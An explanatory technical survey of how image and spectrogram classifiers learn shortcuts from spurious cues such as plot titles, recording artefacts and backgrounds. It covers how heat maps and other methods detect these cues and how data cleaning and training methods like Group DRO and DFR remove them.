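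To explain a decision, the researchers divided the recording into 100-millisecond segments and made about 3,000 copies with different segments silenced or replaced by noise. They ran every copy through the network, then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the network's score from the list of altered segments. They considered the segments most useful for the forest's predictions to be the most important.

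The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, which means that a segment with a cough ranked above a segment without one about 92% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can locate a short sound on which a network relies. The researchers also say that the explanations would expose the problem to someone who didn't know about it, but they didn't test this. That person would still have to listen to the marked segments and notice that coughs kept recurring in one class.

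In one of the researchers' examples, a network trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance, although it mainly used words such as "great". A cough can disturb a network that has never learned to associate coughs with happiness. One marked cough is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, but the evidence is stronger if the cough is marked in many recordings.

The study also tested a popular way to evaluate explanations when the right answer isn't known: masking the segments marked as important and measuring how far the score falls. On recordings of drum sounds, SHAP ranked best of the explanation methods by this measure, but worst when the explanations were compared with the known positions of the sounds. A large fall in the score therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation has found the right sounds.

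This kind of explanation covers only time, so it cannot show whether the network relies on a title or a frequency axis. Silencing a segment darkens a vertical strip of the spectrogram but leaves the title unchanged in all 3,000 copies. The random forest's importance values are also normalised, so slight variations in the score could produce peaks even if the network relied almost entirely on the title. Detecting a steady hum would require masking bands of frequency, and detecting a title would require masking parts of the finished image, including its margin.

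### Putting the marked sounds into words

Recognising what the marked segments have in common takes a lot of listening. Bolaños and colleagues automated this step in their 2026 study of paired sounds, such as applause with laughter. They kept the most important tenth of each recording and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models then described the remaining sound in written captions. For each captioning model, a language model condensed the captions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts typical of that class. The researchers kept a concept if it appeared for at least three of the six captioning models.

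They counted a shortcut as learned if removing the accompanying sound significantly lowered the network's recall, averaged over the target class and the other classes.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Concepts from the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
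| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, it produced only "continuous sound", which would prompt a careful listener to check for wind but might not alert others. It correctly reported no shortcut for the dog and clock pair, where the network hadn't learned to use the clock.

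That pair is the only real test of false alarms. The researchers' explanations of networks trained without the accompanying sounds also didn't mention those sounds, but the recordings for those networks didn't contain them, so there was little chance of anyone describing them. For applause, the method did produce "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers attribute "beep" to music cut off abruptly and "explosion" to a misheard burst of clapping. They regard "crowd noise" as a possible unplanned shortcut, because 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels, but they didn't test whether the network relied on it.

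### Plausible maps and maps that ignore the model

Without a planted cue, it is tempting to trust the explanation that looks most sensible. Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, trained a network on spectrogram images to distinguish two regional variants of a wren's song. It reached an accuracy of 94.8%. They then explained example images with four methods, which gave different answers:

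- LIME, which hides random patches of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the score, highlighted different regions when the researchers ran it again on the same image. Some of these regions were empty.
- SHAP, which averages each region's contribution over many combinations of regions, outlined some relevant parts of the song but gave no conclusive explanation.
- Grad-CAM highlighted the end of the song and, for one variant, often the reverberation after it.
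- DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a plain white image, highlighted only the song.

Faruqui and colleagues treat the highlighted reverberation as a flaw in Grad-CAM and consider DeepLIFT the easiest for birdsong experts to interpret. But reverberation depends on where a bird sings. If the two variants came from places with different acoustics, the network could have used the reverberation as a shortcut, and Grad-CAM's highlighting would have been accurate. The study doesn't establish whether this happened. Removing the reverberation from the recordings and checking whether the scores changed would have been a better test than asking which map looked more plausible.

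A heat map can also look convincing while revealing very little about the network. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation should change if someone replaces those weights with random numbers. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods' maps barely change. Such a map may mostly trace the edges in the picture, so printed letters, which have sharp edges, could stand out whether or not the network used them.

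### Looking for a cue without knowing what it is

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to people who don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as reliant if the cue switched more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class, and as normal if no cue switched 10% or more to any class.

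They then compared heat maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is strong. The table shows results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

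| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant network's map against normal network's map, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

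The first row shows that the maps mark the tag when a network relies on it. But the values in the second row are only somewhat lower, so the maps also tend to mark the tag when the network ignores it. On photographs of dogs, plain gradients were misleading, because they matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). Guided backpropagation matched the tag best in reliant networks, but it also gave the highest values for normal ones, as expected, since it tends to highlight any sharp edge.

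The third row represents someone who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. By their own rule of thumb, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar with three of the four methods, but someone with a single network has no normal one to compare it with and no way to know which differences matter.

All four methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. They may also do poorly with rendering settings such as the colour range, which likewise change how a large area looks without adding an object.

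The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about possible spurious cues and others didn't. For a classifier that relied on a cue, the median answer among those who didn't know was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so explanations made people doubtful but didn't lead them to reject it. Among those who knew, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user has defined with examples. The user therefore has to think of the cue before TCAV can test for it.

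These results are less of a problem for plot titles than for unknown cues, because a title is visible and anyone who has read about the problem can suspect it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend making heat maps of images that contain the suspected cue, for the class that the cue indicates. Comparing those maps with maps from a network that doesn't rely on the cue would also show how much of the heat would appear without that reliance.

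### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. When they replaced heat maps with pure noise, structural similarity to the correct map was still 0.965, and a perfect explanation scores 1.000, so a high score could be very weak evidence that a heat map is correct.

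Their alternative is to train a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the network it came from has a shortcut. They planted a square, a stripe or noise in simple pictures of shapes, and trained 100 networks with each shortcut and 100 without. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those from the remaining 30, where random guessing would score 50%.

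With heat maps, it was right 79.9% of the time for the square, 83.1% for the stripe and 71.7% for the noise. It scored between 83.7% and 90.1% on pictures that belonged to the cue's class but didn't contain the cue, so even those pictures' heat maps contained information about the shortcut. Influential examples, the training images that most affected a decision, gave higher scores overall, between 79.5% and 88.7%.

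Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about unknown shortcuts that people cannot perceive. But a detector like theirs isn't yet much help with a real spectrogram classifier. They trained it on many networks with the same planted cue, so the cue was unknown only in that nobody described it to the detector. To use the method on spectrogram figures, someone would have to train dozens of networks with a given kind of title and dozens without, and the resulting detector might still miss a shortcut based on tick labels.

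### Safeguards in a search for radio signals

*Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, 2026) shows how to make heat maps harder to misread. It examines a network used to find artificial signals from other stars in spectrograms of radio recordings. The network received the spectrograms as arrays, without titles or axes. Imran planted 15,000 signals of ten shapes in real telescope backgrounds and used Grad-CAM on 72 of the results, which he selected by a fixed rule before the analysis.

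He made a heat map of each background with and without the planted signal, then subtracted one from the other to remove heat that was already there. He then compared the average heat along the signal's path with the average along the paths of other signals. He decided in advance that a ratio above 1.3 would mean the heat followed the signal.

For a pulsed signal, the ratio was 2.81, but the network missed nearly all such signals, and planting one typically changed its score by less than 0.003. Heat on a signal therefore doesn't mean the signal had much effect on the overall score. For a steeply sloping line, the ratio was 1.06, which was inconclusive because the lines being compared all started close together and overlapped on the coarse grid. Imran used an intermediate layer to get a 16-by-16 grid, but each cell still covered 16 frequency channels, while the lines were only one or two channels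 wide.

He also erased the hottest regions to test whether the score would fall. He decided beforehand that erasing three regions should remove at least half of the score added by the signal in at least 9 of the 12 images in a group. This happened in only 3, 4 and 7 images in the three groups, so the maps failed. Erasing six regions removed 85%, 68% and 75% of the added score, compared with 0%, 1% and 12% for random regions of the same size, which suggests that the maps did mark regions that mattered. Three regions may have been too few because a line running across the whole image passes through many cells. But he chose six after the first result, and if he hadn't set the earlier criterion, readers might have seen only the successful test.

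Finally, Imran replaced the network's weights with random values, as in the 2018 sanity checks. The trained network's maps were almost unrelated to the random network's, with a rank correlation of 0.029.

Even careful heat maps could not show what was missing from the input. The telescope alternated between pointing at the star and pointing away from it, and only interference from Earth should appear in both kinds of recording. The network never received the recordings made while the telescope pointed away, so it had to classify signals by shape alone. Its heat maps did not distinguish false alarms from correct detections.

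Someone with spectrogram arrays could make a similar difference map by plotting the same array with the suspicious title and with a neutral one. They should also decide before the test how many regions to erase and how far the score must fall to count as a success.

### Detection without heat maps

A heat map shows where a network found evidence, but not which property it used there. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender. Heat maps for a network trained to recognise hair colour highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes. These regions are reasonable for the task, and the maps did not reveal the correlation with gender.

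They searched the dataset instead, using a variational autoencoder. This network has an encoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. They used a version with a stronger penalty, which encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as brightness or position.

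For each number, the researchers measured how much its values differed between classes and how much weight a simple classifier gave it. They then took an image, changed one of the most predictive numbers while keeping the others fixed, and used the decoder to generate images from the results. If these images show a lemon moving closer to the camera, the number represents zoom. A person then decides whether that property should matter for the task.

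The method found a cue in each of the six datasets the researchers tried. The number corresponding to the cue always ranked in the top three, out of 10 or 32, on both measures. Most of the cues were already known, such as the water behind waterbirds. The researchers believe they were the first to notice that photographs of bad lemons tended to be close-ups.

For one of the datasets, the researchers converted 6,380 ASVspoof recordings, some genuine and some produced by one type of synthesis, into spectrograms with a logarithmic frequency axis. Changing one number made the silence at the start of the recording appear or disappear. The method therefore recovered a known recording artefact from the images alone, without a heat map or a trained spoofing detector.

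The method examines only the data, so it cannot show that a particular network uses the cues it finds. The results also depend on settings such as the length of the list. A single number can mix a cue with the task signal. In the COVID-19 X-rays, for example, changing the number for the patient's position could also change how the lungs looked.

For spectrogram figures, the method would probably find differences in colour map more easily than differences in tick labels. The researchers used images of 128 by 128 pixels, in which the digits on a default Matplotlib axis would be about 3 pixels high. An autoencoder could reconstruct such an image fairly accurately even with the digits wrong, so it probably wouldn't learn to encode them in a separate latent variable.

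Another approach is to make the classifier itself easier to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, argue that explanations of single images can mislead people about a network's overall behaviour. They replaced the last layer of trained networks with one that uses far fewer features. For ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy, compared with 2,048 in the original layer. People who saw pictures of five of these features correctly picked the image that the network would score highest for a class 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the original layer and 33% for guessing.

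Wong and colleagues used this approach on a language model that flags toxic comments. Its developers had trained it not to treat words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. The few remaining features suggested that it now treated such words as signs that a comment was harmless. The researchers confirmed this by adding the word "christianity" to three toxic comments, and the model's toxicity score fell below the threshold each time. A feature in a spectrogram classifier that responds to colour bars would need the same kind of test, because the network might also use it to detect bright vertical bands produced by the sound itself.

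## Removing the cue from the data and from the model

If tests show that a classifier relies on a cue, researchers can remove the cue from the images, change how they train the network, or both. Unlike photographs, spectrograms can all be redrawn if the recordings still exist. Training methods matter more when the cue is part of the sound.

### Cleaning the data

Passing the spectrogram array directly to the network leaves no margin. If the software accepts only picture files, Matplotlib's `imsave` function can write the array as an image with one pixel per value and nothing around it. By default, `imsave` puts the first row at the top, which turns a spectrogram upside down, and stretches the colour map over each array's own range, so both defaults need changing. Calling `axis("off")` on an ordinary figure hides the axes but leaves the title, the colour bar and the blank border.

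| Step | Where the cue entered | What the step may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the array directly or save only the plot area | Plot margin | The scale, if it varies between figures |
| Use the same axis limits for every figure | Rendering settings | Detail in classes with a narrow frequency range |
| Use the same colour map and colour range | Rendering settings | Contrast in quiet recordings |
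| Process every class with the same software and settings | Rendering settings and recording | The benefit of cleaning that suits only one site |
| Match loudness | Recording | Loudness that is part of the task |
| Match bandwidth | Recording | Sounds above the common cutoff |
| Split by recording or site | None, since the images don't change | Some of the variety in the training data |

Plotting all spectrograms with the same frequency limits reduces resolution. If the gibbon researchers had plotted both kinds of gibbon from 0.5 to 3.0 kilohertz, the range they used for grey gibbons would have filled only 44% of the height.

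A fixed colour range makes differences in loudness visible, so it works best on recordings of matched loudness. But matching loudness can reveal the equipment. Suppose two recorders have the same internal noise, at −70 decibels, but the calls peak at −20 decibels in one class and −32 in the other. Amplifying the quieter recordings by 12 decibels makes the calls equally loud but raises the noise in those recordings to −58 decibels. With a colour range from −80 to 0 decibels, their background moves from 12.5% to 27.5% of the way along the colour map, while the other class's background stays at 12.5%.

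Loudness can also be relevant to the task. People with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly, so matching the loudness of voices would hide a real symptom. But in a telephone recording, loudness also depends on how the caller holds the phone.

Even small differences in processing can leave detectable traces in images. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) report in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* that networks could recognise preprocessing steps from an X-ray alone. The researchers blurred X-rays to different degrees to imitate a mixture of processing pipelines. Reducing noise only in the recordings from one site could leave a similar trace in spectrograms.

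Bandwidth is simpler to match. Researchers can filter every recording at the lowest cutoff in the collection, much as Bordovský resampled his piano tracks.

All clips from one recording should go into the same split, as in Bordovský's study. Jabbour and colleagues divided their data by patient, since one of their collections averaged 3.84 X-rays per patient. Holding out a whole site is a stricter test, but it is impossible if each class comes from its own site, because the training data would have no examples of the held-out class.

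### Randomising a margin that has to stay

Sometimes the margin has to stay, for example when a service accepts whole figures from users in too many layouts to crop reliably. Researchers can then make the margin uninformative by giving each training figure the margin of another, chosen at random each time the figure comes up in training. In the two-weight model, the slope for a random title is zero when the title weight is zero, so the title weight never grows. The signal weight rises to 5.49, as it would without titles.

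Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do much the same with photographs. They use one network to separate each object from its background and another to fill the hole, then paste the object onto a background from a randomly chosen class. To train the first network, they labeled only a few hundred images, patch by patch. The quality of the filling often mattered little, and scrambled pixels could work well too. Figures from a single plotting script may need neither network if the plot area has the same coordinates in all of them.

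Random tick labels would be wrong for most plots, so it is better to use the same axis limits in every figure and randomise only the title and other text that doesn't describe the scale.

Training an existing network further on figures without titles is a poor substitute. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) stamped symbols for five medical findings on chest X-rays. The symbols appeared on 90% of the training images and were correct on 90% of those. A convolutional network trained on these images had an AUC of 1.000 on test images with correct symbols and 0.001 on images with misleading ones. After further training on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols, its AUC with misleading symbols was still only 0.012.

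The two-weight model suggests why. A blank title has the value zero, so it produces no gradient for the title weight and leaves it unchanged. Random titles would push the weight back towards zero. The remaining dependence on the title does no harm if the network only receives cropped figures, but it can affect predictions again when someone submits a figure with a title.

Palepu and Beam's other network had first learned to match X-rays with radiologists' written reports. After the same further training, it reached 0.648 with misleading symbols, so its original training had made it less dependent on the symbols, though far from immune to them.

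### Waterbirds and its four groups

Much of the research on training methods uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2020 by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each combination of bird type and background is a group.

| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 |
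| Waterbird on land | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 |

The images in the two small groups are counterexamples to the spurious correlation. A classifier that used only the background would be right for 95% of the training images but wrong for all of these counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it classifies worst, would be 0%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, varied the share of counterexamples in a training set of fixed size. The worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-18 was 83% when half of each class were counterexamples, 74% at a quarter, 46% at the original 5% and 22% with none. The network trained without counterexamples still used more than the background. It recognised 99% of landbirds on land, so if it had used only the background, it would have recognised about 1% of waterbirds on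 land, not 22% or more.

The benchmark also has some wrong labels. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the script that built it searched species names for "Tern", which matched "Western", and so counted the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. A model that correctly classifies these birds as landbirds is marked wrong.

### Training by groups

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and the 56 waterbirds on land are only about 1% of them. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the largest group's loss instead, where "largest" refers to the loss and not to the number of images:

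$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image. If the waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, that is the loss training has to reduce.

However, a large network can memorise 56 images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that networks with very many weights may memorise the counterexamples instead of learning the relevant features. The training loss could then be close to zero in every group even though the network still used the background to classify new birds.

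Just Train Twice (2021) does not require group labels for the training images. Researchers train a network for a few epochs and collect the images that it misclassifies in a set E. They then train a second network and give those images a higher weight λ:

$$\min_\theta\ \left(\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i\right)$$

If the first network relies on the shortcut, many of its errors will be counterexamples. But E can also include mislabelled or unusually difficult images, and the method gives those more weight too. Choosing λ and the length of the first training run is also hard without a few images whose groups are known.

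Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR, 2023) retrains only the last layer of a trained network, which turns the network's features into class scores. The layer is retrained as a logistic regression on a set with equally many images from each group. The method is based on the assumption that ordinary training has already formed useful features for the bird, and that the only problem is too much weight on the background. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the success of this kind of retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out data.

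### Penalties and adversaries

If people can mark the irrelevant part of an image, they can penalise the network for responding to it. The "right for the right reasons" loss (2017) adds such a penalty to the usual one:

$$L=-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_n\sum_i\left(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2$$

The first part rewards correct answers, where y is the true label and ŷ the predicted probability for image n and class k. In the second part, A is 1 for pixels that someone marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how strongly the network's log-probabilities respond to a small change in pixel i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An optional third term discourages large weights. For spectrogram figures with the same layout, one mask covering the margin would be enough for the whole collection.

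The penalty covers only small changes to the pixels. A network's answer might stay the same when the title is slightly paler but change when the title is a different word, so the swapping test is still necessary.

Adversarial removal trains two parts of a model against each other. In one common version, an extra classifier tries to predict the cue, such as which recorder made a clip, from the network's features. Training then adjusts the features so that the extra classifier fails:

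$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \max_v\ \left[L_{\text{label}}(\theta,w)-\lambda L_{\text{cue}}(\theta,v)\right]$$

Here θ is the weights of the feature layers, w the weights of the main classifier, and v the weights of the extra classifier. If each class comes from a different recorder, the two goals conflict, because any feature that identifies the class also identifies the recorder.

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, put the adversary in front of the classifier. Their "lens" is a pair of small networks that edits each image before classification. One chooses where to edit, and the other chooses the new pixels:

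$$I'=A\cdot R+(1-A)\cdot I$$

I is the original image, R is the replacement, and A is a map of values that select between them. The lens learns to make classification harder, but it is penalized if it changes more than a set share of the image. It should therefore remove small, very informative areas.

The researchers planted cues in training photographs and tested a ResNet-18 on clean ones. When a coloured dot marked each of ten classes, accuracy was 28.5% without the lens and 70.5% with it, compared with 75.1% for ordinary training on images without dots. In a two-class task, the lens raised accuracy from 51.9% to 74.1% when the cue was a logo, but only from 52.4% to 61.0% when it was a watermark across the whole image.

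This method is risky for spectrograms because it assumes that shortcuts are smaller than the task signal. A bird call that lasts 0.2 seconds in a five-second clip and covers a tenth of the frequency range takes up 0.4% of the plot area. In the experiment with dots, the lens could edit up to 2.5% of an image without penalty, so a lens with the same limit might erase the call.

### What happens without counterexamples

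Roder and Schweighofer compared several methods on Waterbirds, using ResNet-50 networks, with and without the 240 counterexamples in the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| AFR | 78.6 | 22.2 |
| Extra images made with exact bird outlines | 85.7 | 79.1 |
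| Background swapping | Above 92.7 | 92.2 |

AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on images that the original network classified poorly. The values for background swapping come from the margins that Roder and Schweighofer report over the next-best method.

When the training data included counterexamples, every method in the table improved on ordinary training, and DFR came close to background swapping. Without counterexamples, Group DRO, DFR and AFR all did worse than ordinary training. Group DRO had only two groups left, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and a model can classify both correctly from the background alone. DFR had no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land to balance its retraining set. Just Train Twice would have a similar problem, because a first network that used the background would make no errors that identified counterexamples.

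When the correlation is perfect, the labels contain no evidence that the bird matters more than the background, so that evidence has to come from another source. Background swapping provides it by separating the bird from the background and generating the combinations of bird and background missing from the data.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also generate combinations. They paste each cut-out bird onto many random backgrounds, run the images through a pretrained vision encoder and average the resulting embeddings. They then train the encoder to move each image's embedding closer to its bird's average, with one minus the cosine similarity as the loss. An ordinary classifier trained on the trained encoder's embeddings had a worst-group accuracy above 90%, even though its Waterbirds training images contained no counterexamples.

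This is a strong result, but the encoder had already been trained on images of birds with random backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas made those images from the same collections of birds and scenes used to build Waterbirds, so the result doesn't show that a network can overcome a perfect correlation on its own. They report that about 50 cut-out objects were enough for nearly the best results, and that even rough outlines worked.

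Jabbour and colleagues took the extra information from a different task. They had chest X-rays in which a patient's age correlated perfectly with the diagnosis of heart failure. They first trained a network to recognise pneumonia on X-rays without this correlation, then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on heart failure. On test patients whose age did not predict the diagnosis, this method had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for ordinary training. The test set had only 111 patients, so these values are uncertain.

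For spectrograms, researchers could similarly train the feature layers on a related sound task with clean images. That would help less with printed titles if the frozen layers could already detect text, as those of a network pretrained on photographs might.

### What group labels cost

To balance groups, researchers must know which images contain the cue. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues measured how several methods depend on the number of labelled images. One of their datasets, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions. Half of the benign lesions have a coloured bandage beside them, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50, in percent. Without correction, it was 33.5%.

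| Method | 25 labels per group | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 20.6 | 30.3 | 58.4 | 73.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 27.7 | 38.4 | 61.6 | 58.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.8 |

DFR made the network worse with 25 or 50 labels per group but much better with 200. Subsampling makes the groups equal in size by discarding images from the larger ones, which would leave 224 of the 4,795 images in the full Waterbirds training set.

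In their own method, Ahsan and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the classifier's features as a longer list of values, most of which are zero. They set to zero the 1% of entries that correlate most strongly with the presence of a bandage, then convert the list back into features. The original last layer then classifies the image without retraining.

The method worked even when all the labelled images were benign, but its success depended on the network. With the older AlexNet on Waterbirds and 200 labels per group, its worst-group accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 72.1% for subsampling. The method may need a network that already represents the cue fairly separately.

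Equal group sizes don't guarantee a good result either. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selected small training sets from Waterbirds. Ordinary random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, while random selection with a larger share of counterexamples gave 63.7%. With the same group sizes, choosing difficult images gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%, so the choice of images within each group mattered about as much as the balance between groups.

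Group labels for a plot margin can take little effort to produce, because a short program can check whether a figure has a colour bar. In a collection with ten classes, the presence or absence of a colour bar creates 20 groups, and a program could label all of them. Labels for a noise in the recording might have to come from equipment records or from someone who listens to each clip. With 20 groups and 200 labels per group, that would mean labelling 4,000 clips.

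### What last-layer retraining leaves behind

Retraining the last layer can improve worst-group accuracy without removing the cue from the features. Le and colleagues tested this by making a Grad-CAM heat map for each neuron in the second-to-last layer and measuring how much of the highlighted area fell on the cue, either a coloured patch beside a skin lesion or the background behind a bird. The table compares the networks before and after DFR.

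| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average share on the cue, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37%, 71% | 0.40, 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46%, 82% | 0.45, 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | 16%, 76% | 0.23, 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66%, 86% | 0.14, 0.14 |

DFR set between 37% and 89% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the remaining neurons responded to the cue about as much as before. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR mainly changes how the network combines its neurons. For instance, two neurons that respond to a colour bar could cancel each other in the final score, but they might stop doing so if the colour bar were a different size.

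The measurement uses only 50 training images per dataset and relies on Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid can blur the boundary between the cue and the lesion. Still, the result differs clearly from that of pruning connections throughout the ResNet-18, which gave a similar worst-group accuracy on skin lesions, 73%, but lowered the average share on the cue to 0.18. Worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the cue remains in the features.

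Pruning can reduce a model's accuracy on images without the cue. In another experiment, the researchers searched for the part of the network that represented the patch and removed it. The network then recognised malignant lesions about equally well with and without a patch. But its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so the removed part must also have helped it recognise them.

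### A vision-language model that marks regions

Marking the irrelevant regions of thousands of images takes a lot of expert time. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, had a vision-language model do most of this work:

1. They selected the training images that the classifier was most certain about, on the assumption that shortcuts produce confident answers.
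2. They made a heat map of each image and divided the areas that raised the predicted class's score into clusters.
3. GPT-4o received the image, the clusters and an expert's short description of the class, and explained whether each cluster covered a relevant region.
4. A second use of GPT-4o turned each explanation into a yes or a no.
5. The researchers marked the irrelevant clusters and trained the classifier further with the "right for the right reasons" penalty.

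In one test on 1,000 knee X-rays, the researchers added the letter L or R to 50% of the images of healthy knees but only 2.5% of those of arthritic ones. With GPT-4o judging the clusters, their method raised worst-group accuracy by 16 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. GPT-4o's judgments were correct 87% of the time. GPT-5's were always correct, and using it increased the gain to 20 points. Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy more than the GPT-4o version did, but it lowered overall accuracy considerably.

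DFR didn't help with the knees or a set of skin lesions with bandages, although Le and colleagues found large gains from it. Having too few counterexamples may explain the difference. The skin data had only ten malignant lesions with bandages, and the knee data had about a dozen arthritic knees with letters, assuming the two classes were the same size. Ahsan and colleagues found that DFR could do harm even with 25 images per group.

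The strength of the penalty also matters. In a test with handwritten digits and misleading grey squares, a very strong penalty made accuracy collapse, because classifying the digit correctly then had little influence on training.

The vision-language model can only assess regions it can interpret. A hospital letter on an X-ray or a title on a spectrogram is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but a faint line that could be an insect or electrical hum is harder to classify. An expert might be able to describe the difference in words, but GPT-4o's weak results on spectrograms of everyday sounds are a reason to check its answers. Koebler and colleagues also acknowledge that relevant and spurious features don't always occupy separate regions.

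### Choosing a remedy for a margin or a recording artefact

Redrawing the images without the plot margin is better than any of these training methods, because the margin is visible, its position is known, and removing it loses no information about the sound. Researchers who have only the finished images can cover the whole margin with the same block in every figure. Training methods are useful for margins mainly when the model must accept whole figures, in which case randomising the margin is the most direct choice.

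A recording artefact can occupy the same pixels as the task signal, so there may be no separate region to crop or mark. A penalty on marked regions could work for silence at the start of a clip or an empty band at the top of the spectrogram, but not for a noise floor that brightens the whole plot area. Müller and colleagues designed their lens for small local cues and left global ones for future work.

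Background swapping has an audio counterpart for some artefacts, because sounds add together. If two classes were recorded on different recorders, researchers can take background noise from each recorder and mix it into the other class's clips, so that both classes contain both noises. If the noises are equally loud, mixing them raises the background by about 3 decibels, which may hide faint calls. Mixing also doesn't correct differences in echo or frequency response, because these change the sound itself instead of adding to it.

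Group DRO and DFR are more useful for artefacts like these if some recordings break the correlation. Recording a few hundred clips of each class with the other class's equipment would supply such counterexamples and a better test. If that is impossible, training the feature layers on a related task with varied equipment may help, as it did with Jabbour and colleagues' X-rays.

Removing one cue can leave others. *Peel, Don't Whack* added a faint watermark to Waterbirds, giving each image two spurious cues. The watermark had little effect on its own, but it lowered an ordinarily trained network's accuracy by about 9 points on top of the background's effect. After cleaning the margin, spectrogram researchers should therefore repeat the tests for rendering settings and recording artefacts, including tests that change more than one cue at a time.
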